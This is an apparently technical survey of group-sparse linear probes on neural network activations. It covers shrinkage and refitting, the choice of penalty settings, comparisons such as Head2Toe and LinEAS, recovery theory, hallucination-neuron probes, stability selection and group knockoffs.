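Shrinkage is most severe just after a group enters. In the three-group example, the group lasso selects B alone for λ between 1.5 and 2. Even at λ = 1.5, B's weights are only 0.5, compared with 2 without a penalty. Lowering λ further brings them closer to 2 but also adds A and then C to the selection.

The simplest way to remove the penalty's shrinkage is to use the penalty only to select groups, then refit the probe on those groups without it. Four heads of 128 units already give 512 weights, so with a few hundred labels the refit still needs a mild ridge penalty. Refitting can also worsen overfitting, because a noise group is selected when it happens to fit the training labels, and removing the shrinkage lets it fit them more closely. In cross-validation, both selection and refitting must use only the training portion of each split.

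There is little direct evidence on refitting group-sparse probes. Kulick and colleagues compared pruned networks with and without a final stage of unpenalised training, on the small problem of separating two spirals. With the group lasso on incoming weights, they could remove up to 94.9% of neurons with the extra stage and 91.6% without it, while keeping validation accuracy at 90% or more. The difference probably understates the value of refitting, since the penalty was already off during the last 30% of the main training run.

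Adaptive weights reduce the shrinkage within the penalised fit. The researcher fits a preliminary probe, often with a ridge penalty, and divides each group's factor $\sqrt{p_g}$ by the length of its preliminary weight vector. Groups with large preliminary weights are therefore penalised less. With the unpenalised solution as the preliminary fit in the three-group example, the entry points become 8 for B, 4.5 for A and 3.24 for C. B is the only selected group until A enters at $\lambda=4.5$, where B's weights are 0.875, compared with 0.5 when A enters without adaptive weights.

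Faults in the preliminary probe carry over to these weights. If ten layers contain copies of the same signal, a ridge fit splits the probe's weight among them, and the penalty on each copy is then ten times what it would be if that copy were alone. Another option is to replace the group lasso with group MCP or group SCAD, two penalties that stop growing once a group's weights are large. *Group descent algorithms for nonconvex penalized linear and logistic regression models* shows that their paths start at the same $\lambda_{\max}$ as the group lasso path. Both penalties leave strong groups almost unshrunk, but they are not convex, so the solution can depend on where the solver starts.

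### Choosing λ

The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation, which fits the path on part of the data and measures the error on the rest. The λ with the lowest error tends to keep too many groups, because a λ large enough to remove the irrelevant groups would also shrink the coefficients of the relevant ones too much.

Suppose that one group of four units has a strong signal and 100 other groups of four have none. All units are orthonormal, and every correlation has noise of typical size σ. Shrinking the informative group adds about $4\lambda^2$ to the squared prediction error, while lowering λ increases the error from uninformative groups. The expected total error is lowest at about $\lambda=1.45\sigma$, where the group lasso keeps eight uninformative groups on average. To exclude all 100 with 95% probability, λ must be about $2.2\sigma$, which makes the shrinkage error 2.4 times as large.

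The pattern also appears in a simulation by Liang and colleagues with 100 examples and 40 groups of five variables, where four of the groups were informative. Their sparse-group lasso kept four groups at λ = 0.197 and 0.064, five at 0.020, and 23 at 0.006. Cross-validation chose a λ of about 0.01, well below the range where the lasso kept the right number of groups.

If the researcher plans to refit, it makes sense to cross-validate the refitted probe. Shrinkage no longer adds to its error, so there is less reason to choose a small λ.

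The one-standard-error rule takes the largest λ whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the minimum. This gives a shorter list of groups with a barely detectable loss in accuracy. The standard error shrinks as the amount of data grows. For a probe with 90% accuracy, it is about 1.3 percentage points with 500 test examples and 0.13 with 50,000. With more labels, the rule therefore picks a λ closer to the one that minimizes error and may keep more groups, even though the network hasn't changed.

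A fixed budget, such as five heads, doesn't have this problem. It also makes lists comparable across properties and matches the number of components that a researcher can ablate. But the budget may be too small for a property spread over many heads, and the method returns five heads even when the labels are random. The same budget can also give different selections at different penalties. In the example of U and P, a budget of one group gives U at $\lambda=1.5$ and P at $\lambda=0.9$.

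The accuracy lost by limiting the number of weights varies with the task. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis, 2026) used ordinary lasso regression, without a group penalty, to guide an optimisation solver rather than to probe a network. The λ with the lowest validation error kept between 1,282 and 2,043 weights, depending on the type of problem. On small set-covering problems, a budget of about 25 weights raised the solving time only from 3.7 to 3.8 seconds. On large ones, it reduced the number of runs finished within an hour from 69 to 59 out of 100.

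A fixed budget is usually the better choice for a list meant for interpretation or ablation, provided the researcher also reports how much accuracy it loses compared with the cross-validated minimum. The researcher can check how early a group can enter by chance by recomputing $\lambda_{\max}$ for a few hundred random shuffles of the labels, which requires no fitting. If the real $\lambda_{\max}$ isn't clearly higher than the shuffled values, even the first group on the list may be noise.

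### Choosing α

The same λ imposes a different penalty at different values of α, so comparing probes at equal λ is misleading. *Sparse group lasso and high dimensional multinomial classification* compares them at equal numbers of selected groups. Where several λ values give the same number, it uses the smallest, which shrinks the weights least.

Cross-validation may not identify a best α. In simulations from the same paper with 25 classes, where 80% of the weights in the potentially informative part were zero, every α from the lasso ($\alpha=1$) to the group lasso ($\alpha=0$) gave a similar prediction error. In such cases, the choice of α has to depend on the units and the question being studied. For the outputs of attention heads, $\alpha=0$ is the natural setting because their coordinates are arbitrary. For MLP neurons grouped by layer, α should be close to 1 because single neurons can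 matter.

Simon and colleagues use $\alpha=0.95$ by default. For a group of 128 units, this reduces the handicap of a lone informative unit, described earlier, to a factor of about 1.5, compared with about six at $\alpha=0.5$. Fitting a separate path at each of a few values, such as 0, 0.5 and 0.95, is usually enough to show whether the selected groups depend on $\alpha$.

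## Do group penalties predict better than choosing single units?

The few direct comparisons don't show that a group penalty makes a probe more accurate than the lasso does. The clearest are in Head2Toe, a study of image classifiers by Evci and colleagues. Most of the improvement in its probes came from using all layers of the network, and refitting the probes on selected units added a little more. Selecting whole layers instead of single units lowered accuracy on most tasks. Theory for linear regression predicts that grouping helps in some circumstances, but these experiments hardly test those circumstances.

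### Head2Toe's results on 19 tasks

Evci and colleagues wanted to adapt a frozen image network to new tasks without fine-tuning (retraining all of its weights). They observed that fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little, so the fine-tuned output is approximately the original output plus $\sum_i c_i h_i$, a weighted sum of activations from all layers. The coefficients $c_i$ depend on the image, but if they don't vary much between images, a linear probe on all layers could reproduce most of the effect of fine-tuning.

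The experiments used VTAB-1k, a benchmark of 19 image classification tasks with 1,000 training examples each. Some tasks use ordinary photographs, some use specialised images such as medical scans, and the rest, called structured tasks, include counting objects and judging their orientation. The networks were ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, both pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection.

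Head2Toe trains a first classifier with the row-wise ℓ2,1 penalty to rank the units of all layers, then trains a new classifier without a penalty on the top fraction of units. Because the first classifier is used only for ranking, the result is not very sensitive to λ, which just has to be large enough to distinguish the units' contributions. Cross-validation chose the fraction for each task. On ResNet-50, the fraction ranged from 0.1% to 20%, which left about 150 units for counting objects and about 94,000 for grading eye disease.

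The table gives the mean test accuracy over the 19 tasks, in percent.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| All layers, ridge (ℓ2) | 63.3 | 61.8 |
| All layers, lasso (ℓ1) | 64.6 | 62.4 |
| All layers, ℓ2,1 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| Head2Toe (select and refit) | 65.8 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.6 | 63.2 |

Most of the improvement over the last layer comes from using the other layers, not from selecting units. The ridge probe keeps every unit and still gains 6.3 points on ResNet-50, compared with Head2Toe's 8.8, and 9.0 points on ViT-B/16, compared with 10.5. Other layers help most when the task is unlike ImageNet, because the last layer has discarded information that the task needs. When Evci and colleagues added one intermediate layer to the last one, the gain had a rank correlation of −0.75 with a measure of how well the last layer already suited the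 task.

Head2Toe's lead over fine-tuning warrants some caution. The researchers tried 24 settings for Head2Toe but only four for fine-tuning, because each fine-tuning run took far more compute.

### The penalty or the refit?

On average, the ℓ2,1 probe scored 0.3 points below the lasso probe on ResNet-50 and 0.3 points above it on ViT-B/16. The ResNet-50 deficit comes from one task, predicting the camera's elevation in images of toys, where the ℓ2,1 probe scored 34.4% and the lasso probe 40.8%. Over the other 18 tasks, the two averages are almost equal. The ℓ2,1 probe's low score may be due to poorly chosen settings, since Head2Toe ranked units with the same penalty and reached 43.1% on that task.

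Patch Camelyon, the task of detecting tumours in tissue images, shows how much probe scores can differ for reasons other than the penalty. It has only two classes, so the ℓ2,1 penalty is equivalent to a lasso with a different λ. The two probes still differed by 0.6 points on ResNet-50 and 0.3 on ViT-B/16. These gaps must come from tuning or training, and they are as large as the average differences between the penalties.

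Selecting and refitting gave a clearer gain. On ResNet-50, Head2Toe beat the lasso probe by 1.2 points on average. It averaged 3.3 points better on the eight structured tasks but about 0.3 points worse on the other 11. On ViT-B/16, its advantage over the ℓ2,1 probe was 0.6 points, nearly all from two tasks.

This gain can't be credited to the group penalty, because the comparison has no lasso probe refitted in the same way, and refitting removes shrinkage whichever penalty chose the units. The ℓ2,1 ranking is still informative. When Evci and colleagues trained classifiers on successive blocks of 2,048 units from the ranking, average accuracy fell steadily from the top-ranked block downwards.

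### Whole layers against single units

The comparisons so far concern a penalty that selects single units. Evci and colleagues also tested blocks, using one layer from each of 18 parts of ResNet-50, with around 2,000 pooled units per layer and 29,800 in total. They compared three ways of choosing what to keep:

- **By unit:** rank all units by the length of their weight rows, as in Head2Toe.
- **By average over a layer:** rank the layers by the mean of their units' scores.
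- **By layer group:** put all of a layer's weights into one group and rank the layers by the group's Euclidean length.

At equal numbers of units, choosing single units gave higher accuracy on average than choosing whole layers. Whole layers did better on only two tasks, flower recognition and grading eye disease. Evci and colleagues had seen two reasons why whole layers might do better. Choosing among 18 layers leaves less room for overfitting than choosing among thousands of units, and one useful unit may be a sign that others in its layer are useful too. To explain the result, they suggest that combining layers improves the prediction, while taking only the best units from each layer limits overfitting.

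Matching on the number of units gives single-unit selection an advantage. Any set of whole layers is also a set of units, so single-unit selection could in principle make the same choice, and it does worse only if it chooses units badly. With 1,000 examples, that risk evidently mattered less than being able to combine individual units from different layers. Accuracy was also highest with about 1,000 units, which is half of one layer, and a method that keeps whole layers can't select that few.

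The study doesn't report accuracy at equal numbers of layers, which would be the more relevant comparison for a researcher who wants to identify a few components. It also doesn't test smaller blocks such as attention heads.

When Evci and colleagues selected 2,048 of the 29,800 units for each task, most pairs of tasks shared less than 20% of their selected units. The highest overlap was around 40%, between two collections of artificial images with similar characteristics. Two random selections of this size would share about 7%. Later layers supplied more of the selected units overall, but the selections for tasks unlike ImageNet included more units from early layers.

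They repeated each selection with three random seeds but show the agreement between seeds only in a plot. All three seeds use the same benchmark training examples, so agreement between them wouldn't show that the same units would be selected on new data.

### Similar probes on language models

The language-model probes closest to Head2Toe in design use a lasso instead of a group penalty. In *SPIN*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) fitted a separate lasso probe to each layer of a language model. From each layer they kept the units with the largest weights, until these made up a chosen share of the layer's total absolute weight. They then trained a new classifier on the kept units from all layers together.

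In classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, this raised accuracy with GPT2-XL from 91.9% for the last layer alone to 94.9%. One selected unit from each of the 48 layers gave 93.7%, compared with 69.9% for one random unit per layer. With 100 units per layer, the gap was smaller, with 94.6% for selected units and 91.0% for random ones, which is another sign of redundancy.

Selected units from the best single layer reached 94.1%, so using all layers added only about 0.8 points. Evci and colleagues found a much larger improvement on image tasks, but they compared against the last layer, and the best layer is a fairer baseline. SPIN also keeps some units from every layer, so it doesn't show which layers a probe doesn't need.

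Wang and colleagues likewise joined all layers and used an ordinary lasso to pick single units. Other recent probes select one layer. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) fits ridge probes at 12 layers of each model and, for each test portion of the data, uses the layer that was most accurate on the other portions. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) chooses layers on validation data. Choosing the layer on separate data matters because the best of several test scores is partly luck. In *Character Information in Language Models*, picking the layer with the highest test accuracy inflated the result by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task.

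Choosing the best layer in this way is group selection limited to one group. It does not require a group penalty, because a researcher can fit a probe at every layer and compare the results. The same search works for single heads but not for combinations, because the heads of Llama-3.1-8B form more than 45 billion possible sets of four. A group penalty could therefore improve prediction over this search mainly when a property has to be read from several groups together.

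### A sparse-group penalty for steering

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) apply a sparse-group penalty to a language model's layers in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*. Their method, LinEAS, learns how to change activations so that the model's output has a desired property, such as being less toxic. LinEAS is not a probe. It selects units that are useful to change, and a probe may not be able to read the property from those units.

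For each layer $\ell$, LinEAS multiplies the activations by a vector of scales $\omega_\ell$ and adds a vector of shifts $b_\ell$. A unit with scale 1 and shift 0 stays as it was. The training loss $\mathcal C$ compares two sets of texts, such as toxic and non-toxic sentences. For every unit, it measures how far the distribution of changed activations on the first set is from the distribution of ordinary activations on the second. Training learns the changes at all layers together, minimising

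$$\mathcal C+\gamma\sum_\ell\Big[\lambda_1\big(\lVert\omega_\ell-1\rVert_1+\lVert b_\ell\rVert_1\big)+\lambda_G\sqrt{d_\ell}\,\big(\lVert\omega_\ell-1\rVert+\lVert b_\ell\rVert\big)\Big],$$

where $d_\ell$ is the number of units in the layer and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The penalty pulls the scales towards 1 and the shifts towards 0. Each layer has two groups, one for its scales and one for its shifts, and the model leaves the layer untouched only if both groups vanish. Proximal steps during training produce exact zeros.

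Rodríguez and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity on Qwen-7B, using 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Without a penalty, LinEAS lowered the share of toxic continuations on one benchmark from 3.9% to 1.9%. With a stronger penalty, it changed only about 1% of the units and reduced toxicity by a similar amount. The model also predicted Wikipedia text better and scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than when all units were changed.

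That experiment shows that sparsity helps, but it varied the strength of the whole penalty, so it can't separate the effect of the group part from that of the lasso part. The main comparison with other steering methods used no penalty ($\gamma=0$), so LinEAS's good results there aren't evidence that the penalty helps.

The researchers came closer to isolating the effect of the group term when they combined interventions. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, to bring up each of five concepts, such as "night" or "elephant", and then applied two interventions at once. Another language model judged that both concepts appeared in 16% of the resulting stories without a penalty and 19% with both penalty terms. With a single intervention, more sparsity made the intended concept appear slightly less often.

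They also compared interventions for pairs of concepts with human ratings of how similar the concepts are. Sparsity improved the agreement. The best setting used both penalty terms for shifts but no group term for scales. Refitting the nonzero parameters without the penalty brought no improvement, whereas the gain Evci and colleagues found came from a selection followed by a refit.

The group term had a clearer effect on where LinEAS intervened. As it became stronger, the changes concentrated in a few layers, which were largely the same for all five concepts. The changes centred on layers 14 to 16 when the penalty favoured a few units within each layer, and on earlier layers, around 5, 8 and 9, when it favoured dense changes in fewer layers. The balance between the two terms therefore influenced which layers were selected, as in the three-group example. Since concepts as different as "football"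 and "night" led to the same layers, the selection may reflect where steering is easy more than where the model represents a particular concept.

### When should a group penalty help?

Huang and Zhang compare the two penalties in linear regression. Suppose that $s$ of the $p$ weights are truly nonzero, and that $g$ of the $m$ groups cover them. Let $k$ be the total number of weights in those $g$ groups, including any that are zero. With $n$ examples, and leaving out constants, their bounds on the squared error in the weights are

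$$\text{lasso: }\frac{s\ln p}{n},\qquad\qquad \text{group lasso: }\frac{k+g\ln m}{n}.$$

The lasso has to find each of the $s$ nonzero weights among $p$ candidates, and each one adds error proportional to $\ln p$. The group lasso chooses among far fewer candidates because it selects whole groups, so it adds a similar error only once per chosen group. But it also has to estimate all $k$ weights in those groups, even if most of them are zero. It should predict better than the lasso when the nonzero weights nearly fill a few groups, and worse when $k$ is much larger than $s\ln p$.

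Their simulations show both outcomes. Each used 192 examples and 512 variables, of which 64 had nonzero weights. The table shows the error from one run of each setting, calculated as the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true weight vector.

| Where the 64 nonzero weights are | Lasso | Group lasso |
|---|---|---|
| They fill 16 groups of 4 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| They are spread over 16 groups of 16 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

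The lasso ignores the groups, so its error barely changes. In the second setting, the right groups contain 256 weights, more than there are examples, and three quarters of these weights should be zero. Averages over 100 runs favoured the same method in each setting. Uneven group sizes could also hurt, as the lasso did better when the signal lay entirely in groups of one variable and half of the other groups were large.

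A probe on the outputs of all heads in Llama-3.1-8B has $p=131{,}072$ units and $m=1{,}024$ heads. If the signal is in four heads, then $k=512$ and the numerator is about 540 for the group lasso and about $11.8s$ for the lasso. The group lasso then has the smaller bound if more than roughly 46 of the 512 units (9%) have nonzero weights, though the omitted constants could move this threshold considerably.

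Group penalties should usually suit attention head outputs, whose axes are arbitrary. They may not suit MLP neurons grouped by layer, because a few specialised neurons can carry a property.

Both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so the right grouping reduces error most when labels are scarce. But there must be enough labels to estimate the weights inside the selected groups. This may explain why whole layers did badly in Head2Toe, where one layer had about 2,000 units and each task had only 1,000 examples. Estimating weights for four heads with 512 units would be much easier with the same number of labels.

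The theory applies to probes only loosely. It concerns errors in the weights of a regression, while a classifier with inaccurate weights can still predict well. It also assumes that small sets of groups don't contain near-duplicates, but neighbouring layers and many attention heads are near-duplicates of each other. A group penalty can then choose the wrong head without losing accuracy.

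## Does the probe select the right groups, and the same ones on new data?

A group-sparse probe can support three different claims: it predicts the property well, it selects the same groups when fitted to other examples, and those groups are the true ones. A probe can predict well and still switch between two nearly identical heads from sample to sample. It can also select the same wrong group every time if its penalty favours large groups.

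Here the true groups are those with nonzero weights in the best linear predictor that could be found with unlimited data. This definition depends only on the activations and labels, so the network may not rely on those groups. If two heads are exact copies, there are several best predictors, so there is no single true set.

### When the group lasso finds the true groups

*Consistency of the group Lasso and multiple kernel learning* gives a condition for recovering the true groups under squared loss. Let $J$ be the set of true groups and $w_g$ their true weights. Let $\Sigma_{JJ}$ be the covariance matrix of the units in $J$, and $\Sigma_{iJ}$ the covariances between a false group $i$ and those units. With the usual size factors, the condition is

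$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_i}}\,\big\lVert \Sigma_{iJ}\,\Sigma_{JJ}^{-1}\,z_J\big\rVert<1\ \text{ for every } i\notin J,\qquad z_g=\sqrt{p_g}\,\frac{w_g}{\lVert w_g\rVert}.$$

The penalty leaves a correlation of $\lambda z_g$ between each selected group $g$ and the residual (see the section on curved paths). A false group that is correlated with the true ones picks up part of this correlation, and the matrix $\Sigma_{iJ}\Sigma_{JJ}^{-1}$ determines how much. The condition requires this amount to stay below the false group's threshold for entering the probe.

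If the condition holds and λ shrinks at a suitable rate as the number of labeled examples grows, the group lasso finds the true groups and the right weights. If the left-hand side of the condition is above 1 for any false group, no choice of λ achieves both, however many labeled examples there are. These results assume a fixed number of groups and an invertible covariance matrix.

For example, suppose four true heads have units that are uncorrelated both within and across heads, and the probe should read all four heads with the same weight vector. A fifth head adds no information about the label once the four are known, but each of its units has a correlation of 0.3 with the corresponding unit in each true head. The left-hand side is then $4\times0.3=1.2$. The false head correlates more strongly with the label than any true head does, so it enters the path first and stays selected at every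 smaller λ. The four true heads explain only 36% of the false head's variance, compared with the 76% reported earlier for key vectors in Llama-3.1-8B.

The outcome also depends on which directions the probe reads. If the four weight vectors were at right angles, the leftover correlations would add up to only $0.3\times\sqrt4=0.6$, and the group lasso would recover the correct heads.

A single noisy copy of a single true head doesn't violate the condition. If corresponding units correlate at 0.95, the left-hand side is 0.95, which is only 5% below the threshold, and chance variation in a small sample can easily exceed that margin. Strong correlation between groups can therefore cause errors that more data won't remove, when several overlaps add up, and sampling errors, when one overlap is nearly complete.

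According to the same paper, the adaptive weights described earlier can make it possible to recover the right groups even when the condition fails. But they need a good preliminary fit, which is hard to get when a probe has more units than labeled examples.

### A network in which the informative units are known

Nobody knows the true groups in a real language model, so checking a probe's selection requires data built with known groups. Cox and Rogers (2021), in *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks*, trained a small auto-encoder, a network that reproduces its input through a layer of hidden units, on 72 patterns from two categories, A and B. They trained it ten times from different random weights to simulate ten people in a brain-imaging study, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every activation. They also added 28 units that contained only noise.

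Some input and output units were slightly more active for one category, and their preference was the same in every network. The hidden units connecting them also encoded the category, but only in their joint pattern of activity, and a given hidden unit could respond differently in each network. Other input, output and hidden units responded to the patterns without encoding the category.

Cox and Rogers arranged the units along a line in two ways. The localised layout put the informative hidden units next to each other. The dispersed layout spread them over four regions, mixed with uninformative units and shuffled within each region for each network. They compared five methods of finding the informative units. A univariate test examines one position at a time, after smoothing. A searchlight trains a separate classifier on each unit and its neighbours. The other three methods train one classifier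 on all units, with a ridge, lasso, or sparse-overlapping-sets (SOS) lasso penalty.

The SOS lasso applies a sparse-group penalty to each of several overlapping sets of units and sums the results. Each set covered 14 neighbouring positions, seven of them shared with the next set, and included the units at those positions in all ten networks. Each network had its own weights, so a set could be useful in all of them even if the useful units within it differed.

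| Method | Accuracy on new patterns | Informative input and output units | Informative hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate test | not applicable | found | missed in both layouts |
| Searchlight, best radius | not applicable | found half | found almost all when localised, missed when dispersed |
| Ridge | 59.2% | not distinguishable from the rest | not distinguishable from the rest |
| Lasso | 57.2% | found one | found two |
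| SOS lasso | 68.3% | found many | found almost all in both layouts |

The lasso made no false alarms, but it reliably selected only three units. The ridge classifier was about as accurate, but its largest weights fell on informative units no more often than expected by chance. Cox and Rogers plot each method's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate in a bar chart and give no separate figures for the two rates.

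The sets suited the signal in this simulation because neither layout scattered the informative units over unrelated positions. Even in the dispersed layout, the four regions were in the same place in every network, so informative units tended to share a set. The SOS lasso was also fitted to all ten networks together, while each ridge or lasso classifier was fitted to only one, so pooling may account for part of its advantage. Cox and Rogers argue that if the sets were wrong, cross-validation would choose a setting close to the plain lasso. But in their brain data, many combinations of the two penalty terms gave similar accuracy, so cross-validation may not detect a poor grouping.

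Those brain data came from ten people looking at pictures of faces, places and objects. The lasso distinguished faces from the other pictures with 88.6% accuracy and the SOS lasso with 86.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The lasso consistently selected a few areas near the back of the brain, whereas the SOS lasso selected areas in all four lobes. When Cox and Rogers fitted the lasso to the frontal and parietal lobes alone, it still reached 82.2%, so those lobes contained information about faces even though the lasso had not selected them before.

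### The "hallucination neurons" re-examined

Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a very small share of a language model's MLP neurons predicts when the model will hallucinate, or give an answer that the facts don't support. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with an ordinary lasso probe, without groups, and tested whether the selected neurons were special.

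The researchers mainly used Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 348,160 MLP neurons. The model answered each question ten times, with questions drawn from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches). The researchers labelled a question as faithful if all ten answers were correct and as hallucinated if none was, and they dropped the rest. The probe's inputs measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output.

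The table gives the probe's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated case above a random faithful one. Chance is 0.5. The Jaccard column gives the average over pairs of five fits, each on a bootstrap resample of the training data. The last column compares the neurons the lasso selects with the same number of neurons that a ridge probe weights most heavily.

| Dataset | AUROC | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Jaccard similarity | Also on the ridge list |
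|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.820 | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 0.974 | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 0.628 | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

So 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a close substitute that the probe left out. A Jaccard similarity of 0.47 means that two lists of ten share about six neurons. That is far more overlap than chance would give among 348,160 neurons, but 0.47 is below the 0.7 that Cavus and colleagues propose as a guideline for a stable selection. There were also only five resamples. Bootstrap samples from the same data share many examples, so agreement on fresh data would probably be lower. Ridge spreads the weight over all the duplicates, so its small overlap with the lasso list is expected and doesn't show that the lasso chose badly.

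The probes trained on the three datasets also selected mostly different neurons. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. The probe trained on NQ-Open still reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so a probe can detect hallucinations on a dataset without using any of the neurons selected by a probe trained on that dataset. One of the four neurons shared by TriviaQA and BioASQ, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also selected on BioASQ in MedGemma, a medical version of the model.

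For the intervention, Cavus and colleagues used nine neurons selected in a separate run on TriviaQA. They multiplied the activations of these neurons by 0 or by 2 and measured the share of correct answers on 500 questions, with five random seeds.

| Intervention on Gemma 3 4B | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|
| None | 0.496 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 0.472 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 |
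| Random neurons from the same layers | 0.482 |

Suppressing the selected neurons by setting them to zero lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The researchers conclude that the selected neurons have a causal effect that random ones don't reproduce. However, their significance test compares suppressing the selected neurons with no intervention, so it doesn't test the one-point difference between selected and random neurons. On BioASQ with MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 0.486 to 0.477, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 0.504.

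The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should make answers more accurate. One possible reason is that the selection included every neuron with a nonzero weight, and some of these weights may have been negative, marking neurons that are active when the answer is right. The intervention may also have damaged the model's general abilities, but Cavus and colleagues didn't test for this.

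### Would selecting groups be more stable?

A lasso chooses almost arbitrarily among close substitutes, so if ten neurons were equally good, two fits would pick the same one only one time in ten. If those ten neurons formed one group, both fits would select that group. This is a reason to use clusters of correlated units as groups.

The study of hallucination neurons didn't fit a group penalty, so it doesn't show that one would have been stable. Two clusters can be near-duplicates, in which case the penalty may select either one. The selection may also vary because the signal is weak, as it probably was on NQ-Open, where all four neurons had substitutes but the probe was only slightly better than chance. A first test would be to count two selected neurons as a match if they are highly correlated, and measure how much the Jaccard similarity rises.

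Brain decoding offers a direct comparison. Shimizu and colleagues fitted each of their classifiers of depression 1,000 times in repeated cross-validation. For brain activity during a task of finding words in a category, the results were:

| | Lasso | Sparse-group lasso | Group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.5% | 81.1% | 81.3% |
| Voxels per fit | 19 | 1,957 | 2,498 |
| Brain areas selected at least once | 71 | 47 | 31 |

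Only two areas appeared in more than 80% of the lasso's fits, compared with six for the group lasso. The group lasso kept the equivalent of about 19 average-sized areas per fit, and the lasso's 19 voxels can lie in at most 19 areas, so much smaller selections alone don't explain the group lasso's shorter list.

Grouping therefore seems to have made the selection more consistent and more accurate in this study. The selection looks more consistent than it would be on new patients because any two fits shared most of their participants, and because the penalty had no group-size factor and so may have favoured the same large areas each time.

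Comparing stability across groupings also requires a chance baseline. If a probe keeps 24 of 32 layers at random, two selections share 18 layers on average, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.6. For four of 1,024 heads, the chance value is close to zero. A layer-wise probe with a similarity of 0.6 may therefore be selecting at random, while the same value for heads would be strong evidence of consistency.

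### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turn resampling into a selection method. Applied to a group-sparse probe, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the labelled examples, without replacement.
2. Fit the probe over a fixed range of λ values and record every group it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the groups that the probe selected in at least a share $\pi$ of the halves at some λ, with $\pi$ usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

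Let $q$ be the average number of groups selected per half over the whole range of λ, and $m$ the total number of groups. The expected number of false groups on the final list is then at most

$$\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{m}.$$

With $\pi=0.9$ and an average of five selected groups, the bound is 0.03 false groups for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B but 0.98 for its 32 layers, so a short list of layers is much harder to certify than a short list of heads.

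The bound requires two assumptions. The first, a mild one, is that the probe does no worse than random guessing. The second is that the selection of false groups is exchangeable. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains this as every noise variable having the same chance of being selected. Network activations are likely to violate the second assumption, because a false head that resembles a true one is much more likely to be selected than an unrelated head. Groups of different sizes can also violate it.

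*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes both assumptions by repeatedly splitting the data into two halves and fitting the probe to each. Its guarantee limits the number of groups on the final list that a single fit would rarely select, rather than the number of false groups. For instance, if a method picks 50 of 1,000 variables on each half and the threshold is 0.6, the final list contains on average at most a quarter as many variables with below-average selection probability as a single fit does. The guarantee doesn't cover a near-copy that the probe often selects by mistake. The method therefore shows that a selection is repeatable, which is the second of the three claims, but it doesn't establish the third.

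Stability selection can also miss a real signal. If two heads are near-duplicates and the probe selects one in half of the fits and the other in the rest, both fall below a threshold of 0.6. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that one can instead track how often at least one member of a set is selected. For these two heads that would be 100%, and the researcher could report that the property is readable from one or the other.

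"Stability Selection" also proposes randomly varying the penalty for each variable in each fit, so that a false variable doesn't benefit from the same overlap with the true ones every time. The paper proves that this randomised lasso can recover the true variables even when the lasso's own recovery condition fails. In a test with 115 samples and 4,088 genes, all but six genes were shuffled across samples, which made the shuffled genes uninformative. A lasso with cross-validated λ selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six intact genes stood out clearly, and with random penalties all six ranked above every shuffled gene. A group version would vary each group's size factor, but the proof covers only the lasso.

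All these results assume independent examples. Tokens from one document are not independent, so a researcher probing token activations should draw whole documents.

### Group knockoffs

Knockoffs are artificial variables that compete with the real ones. Dai and Barber (2016), in *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression*, extend the method to groups. From the activation matrix $X$, and without looking at the labels, they build a matrix $\tilde X$ of the same size such that

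$$\tilde X^{T}\tilde X=X^{T}X,\qquad \tilde X^{T}X=X^{T}X-S,$$

where $S$ is zero except in the blocks that belong to a single group. The copy of a head is then correlated with all other heads exactly as the original is. Only its correlation with its own original can differ.

The researcher fits a group lasso to the originals and copies together, and notes the λ at which each group enters. A head that adds nothing beyond the other heads is equally likely to enter before or after its copy, whereas a true head should usually enter first. At any λ, the number of copies that have beaten their originals therefore estimates how many false heads have beaten their copies. The method uses the smallest λ at which

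$$\frac{1+\text{copies that entered before their originals}}{\text{originals that entered before their copies}}\le r,$$

and selects the originals in the denominator. This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of false groups among those selected, at or below $r$. With $r=0.2$, the method has to select at least five groups or none, so it can't certify a list of three heads at that level.

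Groups help because units within a head are often strongly correlated. A copy of a single unit would have to match that unit's correlations with its neighbours, which would make the copy nearly identical to the original. Copying the whole head at once removes that requirement. Dai and Barber expect the largest gain when correlations are high within groups and low between them.

Neighbouring layers and many attention heads are the opposite case. If a head can be predicted almost perfectly from the others, its copy must be almost the same as the original, and the two enter the model at nearly the same λ. The guarantee still holds, but the method then tends to select nothing, which is reasonable when the data can't separate the groups.

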